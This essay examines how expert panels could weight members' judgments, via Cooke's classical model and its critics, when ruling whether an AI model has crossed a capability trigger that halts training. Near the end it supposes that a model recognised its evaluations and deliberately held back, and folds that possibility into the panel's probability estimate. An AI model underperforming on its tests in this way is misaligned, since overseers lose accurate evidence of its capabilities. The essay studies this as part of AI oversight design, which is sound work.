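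For a percentage, the range can be 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 then has bins covering 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range and an information score of 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the expert's interval roughly doubles the score, but this increase is small compared with the penalties for poor calibration. Cooke designed the score this way so that no amount of precision could make up for being wrong too often (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). Within a panel, information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

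### From scores to weights

An expert's raw weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

wᵢ = Cᵢ × Iᵢ if Cᵢ ≥ α, and wᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The analyst divides each raw weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1, and uses them in a linear pool:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x),

where fᵢ is the probability distribution drawn through expert i's percentiles and n is the number of experts. The result is a single distribution, which the analyst can score on the calibration questions as if it came from one more expert.

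If the two experts with scores of 0.62 and 0.00014 are equally informative, the first gets about 4,500 times the weight of the second. Even if the second were three times as informative, the ratio would still be about 1,500. Both ratios seem out of proportion to the results, since the first expert's ranges contained 16 answers and the second's contained 10. They are so large because C measures how surprising a result would be if the expert were well calibrated, and the same pattern of errors quickly becomes more surprising as the number of questions grows. The ratio therefore depends on how many questions the analyst asked as well as on how much the experts differ. If the same shares in each bin came from only ten questions, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.017, and the ratio would be about 50.

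The choice of cut-off can matter just as much. Cooke describes three ways to set it. The analyst can pick a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. In the third way, called optimisation, the analyst tries each possible cut-off and keeps the one that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Another variant, item weights, uses each expert's information score on each question instead of their average, so experts count for less on questions where they give wide ranges.

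Panel members who receive no weight may well feel insulted. Cooke answers that a smaller group has already captured what they had to contribute, and that their reasons still go into the record. Their percentiles also help set the plausible range. In a 2012 study of ice sheets, only two of ten experts had any weight in the optimised pool, but removing one of the other eight from the panel cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

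Analysts often average the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions, which is simpler but usually a mistake. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a narrow range in which neither expert expects to find the answer. A linear pool averages the distributions, so it still gives weight to both experts' ranges. In the salmonella study, the average of the 48 medians was 533, whereas the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

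The method is awkward for panels that rule on triggers, because it was developed for continuous quantities and whether a trigger has been met is a yes-or-no question. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more calibration questions and the standard software doesn't include it. If the trigger is defined by a number, a panel can instead read the probability off a distribution for that number, as with SHELF. For example, if an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the ratio of AI progress with and without AI's help are 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0, and the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring percentiles, the chance that the ratio is at least 2 is 42.5 per cent. In a linear pool, the panel's probability is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

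### Weights compared with a plain average

Equal weighting is the obvious alternative, and it requires no test of the experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared it with performance weighting in 33 studies that clients had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke graded each pool by multiplying its calibration score by its information score.

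The first comparison of the pools was in-sample, using the same questions to set the weights and to grade the results. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies, typically scoring more than three times as high. But this is a weak test, because the weights favour whoever happened to do well on those questions.

For the harder test, cross-validation, they set the weights on 80 per cent of a study's questions and scored both pools on the rest. In a study with ten questions, they set the weights on eight, scored the pools on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 possible choices of eight. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.44. Results ranged from 7.5 times the equal-weights score in a study of flight crew errors to less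 than half of it in one on surgical procedures.

Cooke and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting did better in 42 of the studies, and the odds against that happening by chance are more than five million to one.

Performance weighting won entirely because its ranges were narrower. On questions that had played no part in setting the weights, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) reports simulations in which a mildly overconfident expert, whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth 80 per cent of the time, averaged 0.41 on five questions. The comparison is loose because the number of questions differs, but it suggests that performance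 weighting makes estimates more precise but slightly overconfident. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate. A panel with a bar of 20 per cent should be warier, because its ruling may depend on a tail of the distribution that an overconfident pool makes too thin.

The benefit of performance weighting also depends on how well calibrated the best expert is. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 2.1 times as high as the equal-weighted one on new questions, compared with 1.2 times when no expert did that well. Weighting can't make up for knowledge that the whole panel lacks. In a study of antimicrobial resistance in Spain, included in Cooke's 2022 update, all five experts did so badly that the calibration score was about 0.00001 with equal weights and about 0.00004 with performance weights.

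If a panel wants only a single best estimate, most of the gain comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, and much less from weighting the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared errors on 570 questions. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equal-weights pool. This implies that errors under equal weights were only about 13 per cent larger than under performance weights.

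*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, published in 2025, examines whether performance weights do better only because Cooke also designed the scoring. It applies five measures of accuracy to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies, and four of them favour performance weights over equal weights. The exception is the continuous ranked probability score, a common forecasting measure that lets a forecaster offset some inaccuracy with a narrower distribution. The study concluded that this measure misses important biases. Its results make it harder to dismiss the earlier findings as a product of Cooke's scoring, although the studies behind them used his method.

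### Do experts really differ?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning that they scored at least 0.05, the conventional cut-off. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, counted 133 statistically accurate experts out of 516 (26 per cent) in the larger collection.

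Pools do much better than individuals. Hanea and Nane examined 222 pools from 74 studies, a third of them with equal weights, and only 6.7 per cent scored below 0.05 on the questions used to build them. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow but in different places, so the pool covers a wider range than any one member's. This is a point in favour of equal weights, which correct a good deal of overconfidence without anyone having to identify the overconfident experts.

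Low scores may be partly bad luck. An expert may have been tired, or the analyst may have picked unsuitable questions. Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that all the differences between experts are noise of this kind, which would make weights pointless. They test it by scrambling panels. For each calibration question, a computer randomly reassigns the answers among the experts, so "scrambled expert 1" might have one member's answer to the first question and another's to the second. This spreads any real skill randomly across the panel. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the scrambled panels with the real ones.

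If the differences between experts were due to chance, a real panel's average calibration score would be above the median of its scrambled versions about half the time. It was above the median in 42 of the 49 studies and in the top 5 per cent in 20, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The differences are therefore mostly real, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had none.

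They then argue that rejecting the hypothesis also undermines the case for equal weights. This doesn't follow, because experts may differ in skill even when a short test is too crude to show which of them is better. Cooke's own simulations (2013) compare a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher score 24 per cent of the time with five questions and 14 per cent with ten. With ten questions, that expert also passes the 0.05 cut-off nearly half the time.

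### Clemen's objections

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised two questions that have shaped the argument since: whether the weighting gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs about every question, and how well the method performs on questions not used to set the weights.

Cooke's model guarantees that, with a suitable cut-off, experts get their highest expected score over a long series of questions by stating the percentiles they really believe. The guarantee doesn't cover individual questions or a test with only ten. Clemen's question suggests scoring each answer separately, as weather services often do, but Cooke (2008) argued in *Response to discussants* that such scores reward the wrong thing.

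The argument rests on two imaginary forecasters who each predict rain for 1,000 days. Each gives a 5 per cent chance of rain on 100 of the days, 15 per cent on another 100, and so on up to 95 per cent. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated: it rains on 5 of the 100 days given a 5 per cent chance, on 15 of those given 15 per cent, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 per cent and always rains when it is above. A standard score based on squared errors rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 against 0.665. Cooke considers this absurd because the second forecaster is badly calibrated.

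But a panel that has to say yes or no would be better off with the second forecaster. Suppose someone takes precautions whenever the forecast is 20 per cent or more, and a missed rainy day is as bad as four needless precautions. With the first forecaster, that person takes 320 needless precautions and misses 20 rainy days, which is as bad as 400 needless precautions. With the second, the person takes 300 needless precautions and misses no rainy days. The second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, just as a panel needs experts who can tell models that have crossed a trigger from models that haven't, but neither of the classical model's scores measures that ability directly.

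To answer the second question, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights from the rest and used the new weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that the procedure is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly.

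A coin example shows how this happens. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. If weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two deserve equal weight, and the pool gives heads 50 per cent. When one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, so the pool gives heads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent and the missing tail only 32 per cent. Likewise, when a head is removed, the pool gives it only 32 per cent. Over all ten tosses, the pool appears to be (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about a hundredth, as good as it really is.

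Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 questions each, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Other researchers who removed one question at a time got mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found in 2008 that performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009) they found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies.

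Cooke is right about the bias, but his evidence for it also counts against the method. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, removing one of the 23 questions could lower the leading expert's weight from 0.77 to 0.41 or raise it to 1. An analyst can therefore have a large influence on the weights by deciding whether to include a single question.

Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem to beat. Cooke replied that a good winemaker can blend grapes into excellent wine, but nobody would expect to improve that wine by mixing finished bottles.

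### Bolger and Rowe's objections

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader case against weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because nobody has a reliable and valid way to measure expertise in the subject itself. A calibration score measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, which is a different skill. An expert may understand ice sheets better than anyone else on a panel and still give ranges that are too narrow.

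Cooke (2015) replied to Bolger and Rowe under the same title as their paper, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objecting that their evaluation did not use a large body of public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), whose subtitle states that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

In the data, performance weights usually do better than equal weights on further calibration questions, and Bolger and Rowe needed to address that. But the same analysts wrote those questions and the ones used to set the weights, on the same subjects. A better experiment would score both pools on the questions clients wanted answered, once the answers were known, and would vary the number and kind of calibration questions. Analysts can seldom do this because they usually consult experts on questions whose answers won't be known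 for a long time.

### How high the sea could rise

Michael Oppenheimer criticised the IPCC in 2007 for not asking ice experts for their probabilities. He later worked with Cooke on *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), which asked 20 experts for theirs and applied the classical model with 16 calibration questions.

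The experts gave percentiles for three processes in each of the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later paper on the same study, reproduces one of the questions: if the world warmed by 5 degrees by 2100, how many millimetres would Greenland add to sea level through accumulating snow, run-off of meltwater and discharge of ice into the sea? This breakdown let specialists answer questions about what they study. The analysts then combined the answers, and allowing for links between the processes raised the estimates by about 15 per cent.

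With 2 degrees of warming, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 81. With 5 degrees, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres. After adding the expansion of warmer water and melting glaciers, Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile of the total rise above 2 metres and recommended that planners consider such scenarios. The highest figure in the IPCC's 2007 table was 59 centimetres. By 2200, Bamber and colleagues' 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

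Performance weights seemed to help. On the 16 questions, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.94, compared with 0.13 for the equally weighted pool, and its information score was 70 per cent higher.

The weights were unstable, though. Cooke and colleagues (2020) recalculated them for all 560 ways of leaving out three of the questions. Eight of the 20 experts got some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1, so any of those seven could have determined the result alone, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used. The sea-level estimates may have varied less, because experts with very different scores may give similar answers about the ice. Cooke and colleagues concede that such checks validate the method of weighting in general but not any particular set of weights.

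### The nine experts, weighted

On the hypothetical AI panel, the experts disagree so widely that the ruling depends on their weights. Suppose that seven of the nine fail the cut-off, about the usual proportion, and only D and H keep a weight. D puts the probability that the model has crossed the trigger at 10 per cent, and H puts it at 60. If D's weight, based on the calibration questions, is 0.6 and H's is 0.4, the pooled probability is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 per cent. This is above the bar of 20, so the panel orders a halt. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled probability is 15 per cent and training continues. The ruling changes when H's weight reaches 0.2.

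Small changes can move the weights that far. Suppose D and H are equally informative and have answered 20 calibration questions. The true answers fall 2, 8, 8, 2 across D's bins, which gives D a calibration score of 0.62. The table shows how the weights change with two slightly different results for H, and with a higher cut-off.

| H's true answers in each bin | H's calibration score | Cut-off | Weight on H | Pooled probability (per cent) | Ruling |
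|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 25 | Halt |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 17 | No halt |
| 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0 | 10 | No halt |

The first two rows differ only in the true answer to one calibration question, which is just below H's 95th percentile in one row and just above it in the other. That answer might be the number of contaminated beef samples or last month's score on a coding test, yet it determines whether a developer must stop training. In the third row, H's answers are the same as in the first, but the analyst has set a stricter cut-off, so D decides alone.

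The procedure is more transparent than a meeting, since anyone with the experts' answers can recalculate the weights. Nobody gets extra weight for being senior or loud. But the analyst should still fix the questions and the cut-off before seeing any estimates about the model. The panel should also publish the equal-weight result, here 24.1 per cent and a halt, and show how the ruling changes when each calibration question is left out in turn. The rules should state in advance what happens if leaving out one question reverses the ruling, because the test would then not have shown convincingly whether D or H deserves more trust.

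## Whether a track record carries over to questions without precedent

Even if the calibration questions showed beyond doubt that D was a better judge than H, the panel would still have to assume that D's advantage extends to the trigger. That is easy to accept when experts on food poisoning answer questions about contaminated beef. An AI panel would be using questions that have answers to decide whom to trust on one that doesn't have an answer yet. The argument for doing so has three premises:

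1. Some questions about AI resemble the question about the trigger, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, while the experts don't.
2. These questions are numerous enough, and independent enough of one another, to separate skill from luck.
3. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well on these questions also judge it well on the trigger.

If all three conditions hold, the panel should give those experts more weight. But the conditions are hard to satisfy together. The more closely questions resemble the trigger, the more their answers tend to depend on how fast AI is progressing, which makes the questions less independent of one another.

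### AI questions with known answers

Test results that a developer hasn't yet published are the easiest source of calibration questions. Jackson and colleagues report wide agreement that such results are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be. This is a serious objection to calibrating a panel on them if the panel has to estimate harm, but a milder one if it has to rule on a capability trigger.

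A bigger problem is that the answers themselves are becoming vague. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by 5 March a new model had already reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too conservative. But METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test such models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an expert had put the model's time horizon between 15 and 40 hours, nobody could say whether the answer fell inside that range. The analyst could instead ask experts to predict METR's published estimate, which is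 a definite number, but then the question is partly about METR's methods.

Counts of incidents, such as cyberattacks in which criminals used AI, look more like the beef question. Jackson and colleagues found problems with these too, because reports are selective, sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. An expert who knows how incidents get reported could do well on such questions even without knowing much about AI.

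Uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, come closest to the question behind a weapons trigger. Active Site, a non-profit, ran one in 2025 with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet and the rest also had AI models. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 specialists and skilled forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

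This is a good calibration question because the answer was soon available and nobody could look it up beforehand. But the percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so one or two more successes would have changed the apparent effect of AI from slightly negative to slightly positive. Trials like this are also slow and expensive. The models in this one dated from the summer of 2025, so a panel ruling on a new model would be scoring its experts on what they knew about older ones.

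AI questions can even go out of date while experts are answering them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the institute's regular panel that opened on 20 April 2026. The institute asked for the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, this time at an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If this had been a calibration question, anyone who answered in the last three days would have had an unfair advantage. An analyst can avoid that by having everyone answer in one sitting, but still can't reuse the question for the next panel.

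So usable questions exist, at least for capability triggers. The analyst would have to write most of them from scratch each time, and would find it much easier to write twenty about test scores than about anything else.

### When twenty questions are worth ten

The calibration score treats each question as separate evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, worked out the effect of questions sharing a cause. If that cause behaves unexpectedly, many of the true answers move the same way, and an expert who made one understandable mistake appears to have made several separate mistakes.

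Suppose an expert answers 20 questions about how new models will score on various tests, and progress turns out faster than almost anyone expected. The expert's four bins, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 4, 12 and 4 of the true answers. The calibration score is 0.009, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the expert fails. But if the 20 questions carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the score is 0.12 and the expert passes.

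In Calleo's simulations, perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time. When the questions were fairly strongly linked, 10 per cent of the experts did so on a test of 10 questions, 26 per cent on a test of 30 and 62 per cent on a test of 100. Longer tests made the problem worse because they added apparent evidence much faster than real evidence. In the worst case, the figure was 68 per cent, and 100 questions were worth about 13 independent ones. Calleo also proved that if the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no test, however long, is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

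Real studies also seem to have this problem. Calleo examined three studies in which experts answered similar questions about several regions and periods, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, although this figure depends a good deal on how the analyst models the links between questions. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts Calleo scored were below 0.001, yet a single expert got 98 per cent of the weight. Correcting for the links raised the scores, but the panel still did poorly.

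Most published studies don't record enough about their questions to estimate the links between them, so Calleo tried different assumptions for 45 of them. If the questions provided only as much information as four fifths as many independent questions, more than 5 per cent of the total weight would shift between experts in 29 per cent of the studies. If they provided only as much as half as many, that would happen in 44 per cent of the studies, and the expert with the most weight would change in 9 per cent. The share of experts scoring below 0.05 would also fall from 75 to 53 per cent, so the test may produce some of the overconfidence that experts are known for.

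This is a serious problem for AI questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection. Scores on coding, mathematics and biology tests all depend on the same computing power and training methods, and the number of incidents also depends on what the latest models can do.

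Misjudging the pace of progress is some reason to give an expert a low score, because a panel on AI needs experts who understand that pace, particularly for a trigger like Anthropic's, which is about pace. But the test measured their judgment of it only once. An expert who expected fast progress for bad reasons would score very well on all 20 questions, and Calleo shows that a single set of answers can't fully separate an expert's bias from a surprise that nobody could have foreseen. The analyst could add questions on unrelated subjects, such as crop yields and shipping, but skill on those is less likely to carry over to AI.

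The correction can reverse a ruling. In one of the earlier cases, the true answers were spread 2, 8, 8, 2 across D's four intervals and 3, 7, 7, 3 across H's. If the 20 questions count as only 10, D's score rises from 0.62 to 0.83 and H's from 0.10 to 0.38.

| Questions count as | Weight on H | Pooled probability (per cent) | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent ones | 0.14 | 17 | No halt |
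| 10 independent ones | 0.31 | 26 | Halt |

Only the analyst's assumption about how closely the questions are linked has changed, and 20 answers are too few to check it well. The standard software already lets the analyst scale down the number of questions, but the method's guide discourages using that setting to steer results. Calleo adds a way to estimate what the setting should be.

In Calleo's simulations, pools built with the fairer, corrected scores forecast new questions about as well as pools built with the ordinary scores, or slightly worse. The ordinary score penalizes every expert too heavily, but it penalizes those who really are badly calibrated the most, and a pool loses little by excluding a few good judges if other good ones remain.

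How the analyst used the scores made far more difference. Optimised weighting gave nearly all the weight to one or two of the eight simulated experts, as it usually does, and did little or no better than equal weighting. When Calleo instead weighted every expert in proportion to their score, errors were 13 to 19 per cent lower than with equal weighting. The simulations assume that experts' skill carries over to new questions, so they can't show that it does for real experts. They do suggest that a panel on AI risk should avoid optimised weighting, which is also the method most likely to let a single person decide the ruling.

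The cross-validation that supports Cooke's method is open to the same objection. Calleo notes that if one surprise affected all of a study's questions, experts who happened to be right about it would do well both on the questions used to set the weights and on those held back to test them. Keeping linked questions on the same side of the split would make the test fairer.

### How forecasters have done on AI

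Evidence on whether skill carries over has to come from people who answered both kinds of question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, made up of specialists and of superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events. They forecast near-term developments and the chance of catastrophe by 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to advances AI later made.

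| What happened | Superforecasters (per cent) | Specialists (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A panel that had weighted its members by their record on political questions would have given more influence to the superforecasters, whose AI forecasts were less accurate.

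The trial with the novices reversed the order of accuracy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the AI group was 16 per cent and that of the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, was 40; the actual figure was 5.2. The groups of forecasters were small and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them, but the order held in most of their checks. The two exercises suggest that specialists are better at predicting how models will score on tests, and superforecasters at predicting how little difference the models will make in practice. A weapons trigger involves both kinds of prediction. If the pattern is real, an analyst who uses test scores as calibration questions will favour the specialists, and one who uses uplift trials will favour the superforecasters.

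Since then, forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and again found that superforecasters underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were closest, and expected slightly too much. Weights based on that record would give the most influence to company leaders, who would then be judging their own models. Simply favouring whoever expects the fastest progress is not safe either. AI 2027, a well-known scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to 75 per cent.

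In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. As an example of forecasters underestimating AI, Alexander cites the summer of 2026, when they gave it only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. A single forecast proves little, but this one fits the pattern of the others.

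None of this tests the third premise directly. To examine it, the institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters held much the same spread of views as the others, so giving them extra weight would have changed the group's answer very little. The result doesn't show whether skill carries over, because nobody will know who was right about 2100 for a long time.

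Parry and colleagues found something similar on a more immediate question, the risk of a large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent among all participants and 0.18 per cent among the 15 who had been most accurate about the trial. Selecting the most accurate forecasters didn't settle the disagreement, because the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a factor of more than 70.

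Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a panel's weights identified exactly whom to believe, about half of the variation would, on average, remain.

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of the whole group was more accurate than a typical member's by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. This record gives a panel good reason to combine its members' estimates, but only weak reason to give some much more weight than others. Calibration questions are still useful for identifying a member whose ranges hardly ever contain the truth, but they can't yet justify choosing between D and H.

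### A range or a single answer

Some critics think the search for the right weights is a mistake, because the panel shouldn't reduce its opinions to one figure at all. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made this argument in *Keep It Complex* (2010), where he showed the results of 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave narrow ranges, but their results differed so much that a government could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies. Stirling argued that pressure for a single answer hides this disagreement and exposes advisers to political manipulation. He wanted experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, meaning several answers, each with the assumptions or values under which it holds.

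A conditional forecast can remain useful even when experts misjudge how soon its condition will be met. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants thought that wouldn't happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Most of the experts were wrong about the timing by at least five years, but readers could still switch to the 1.5 per cent estimate.

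It is less clear whether they should have done so. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3's result, its median risk for 2028 was 0.3 per cent. The earlier experts had given the same figure as their baseline, but 1.5 per cent if AI passed the test. The two surveys defined the outbreak slightly differently, and few members of the second group may have had the test in mind. Still, people may not believe their own conditional forecasts once the condition comes true, and a panel that publishes such forecasts should check whether its members do.

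Earthquake experts have the most developed procedure for reporting a range. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, concluded in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the studies had handled their experts. In Livermore's study, for instance, the average hazard estimate depended heavily on one of five ground-motion specialists.

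In the most elaborate version of the SSHAC process, experts first attend workshops where they hear from and question the advocates of competing theories. Each expert must then act as an evaluator instead of an advocate, setting out the possible models and weighting each by how well the evidence supports it. Together, the experts try to represent the centre, body and range of the views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had done the same work. A facilitator challenges the experts in discussion instead of scoring them on calibration questions, then combines their assessments, normally with equal weights. The process produces a full probability distribution for the hazard and records the source of each disagreement.

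An AI panel could adopt the evaluator's role. Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend using several risk models at once, since a gap between their results shows which assumptions matter most. But a trigger requires a yes or a no. If a panel reports "between 2 and 80 per cent", training still either continues or stops the next day, so the panel has in effect chosen whichever is the default. Stirling might answer that politicians should make the choice openly, with the full range in front of them. That would be reasonable for an energy law, but it defeats the purpose of a trigger, which is to settle the consequence before anyone knows which company will bear it.

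Seismologists' clients also need a single number, because a nuclear plant can be built to only one standard. The experts report the full hazard distribution, and American regulators base the standard on its mean, under a rule fixed in advance.

The nine experts could do this too, and conditional answers would make their ruling easier to challenge. Suppose they suspect that the model recognised its tests and held back. Their mean estimate of the probability that it has crossed the trigger is 45 per cent if it held back and 8 per cent if it didn't. If q is the probability that it held back, the overall probability is 8 + 37q per cent, which reaches the bar of 20 per cent when q is about 0.32. The panel still has to estimate q and rule, but the developer or a dissenting member now knows that the ruling depends on whether the model held back, and can run new tests to find out.

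## Dominant members and strategic answers

When an analyst gives one expert more weight than another, everyone can see it. But members also gain influence in ways nobody decided on, such as by seeming more authoritative than their colleagues, speaking and voting before them, or submitting a number they don't believe. A procedure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

### Status and confidence

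People defer to senior colleagues because they expect them to know more. *Expert Status and Performance*, by the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues, tested that expectation by asking experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts agreed closely about one another's standing, but standing was a poor predictor of who answered well. Experience does improve judgment in jobs such as weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. Nobody who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe gets that kind of feedback, so a long career is weaker evidence of good judgment.

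Confidence can mislead a group even when no member outranks another. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues described experiments in which pairs of people tried to spot a faint target in the same displays and settled disagreements by talking. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member alone, but pairs of very different ability did worse, which *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* examines further. The results fit a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are and choose the more confident person's answer. In that model, talking does harm when one person is less than about 40 per cent as sensitive as the other, because the pair gives both people's confidence equal weight. A panel that mixes virologists with machine-learning researchers probably has gaps that large on some questions, though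 its members at least know each other's training.

### What only one member knows

A group can also overlook what a member knows even when no one dominates the conversation. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83 per cent of the groups chose A.

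In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two each. Together they still had the full list, and the instructions warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member alone can see which option is best.

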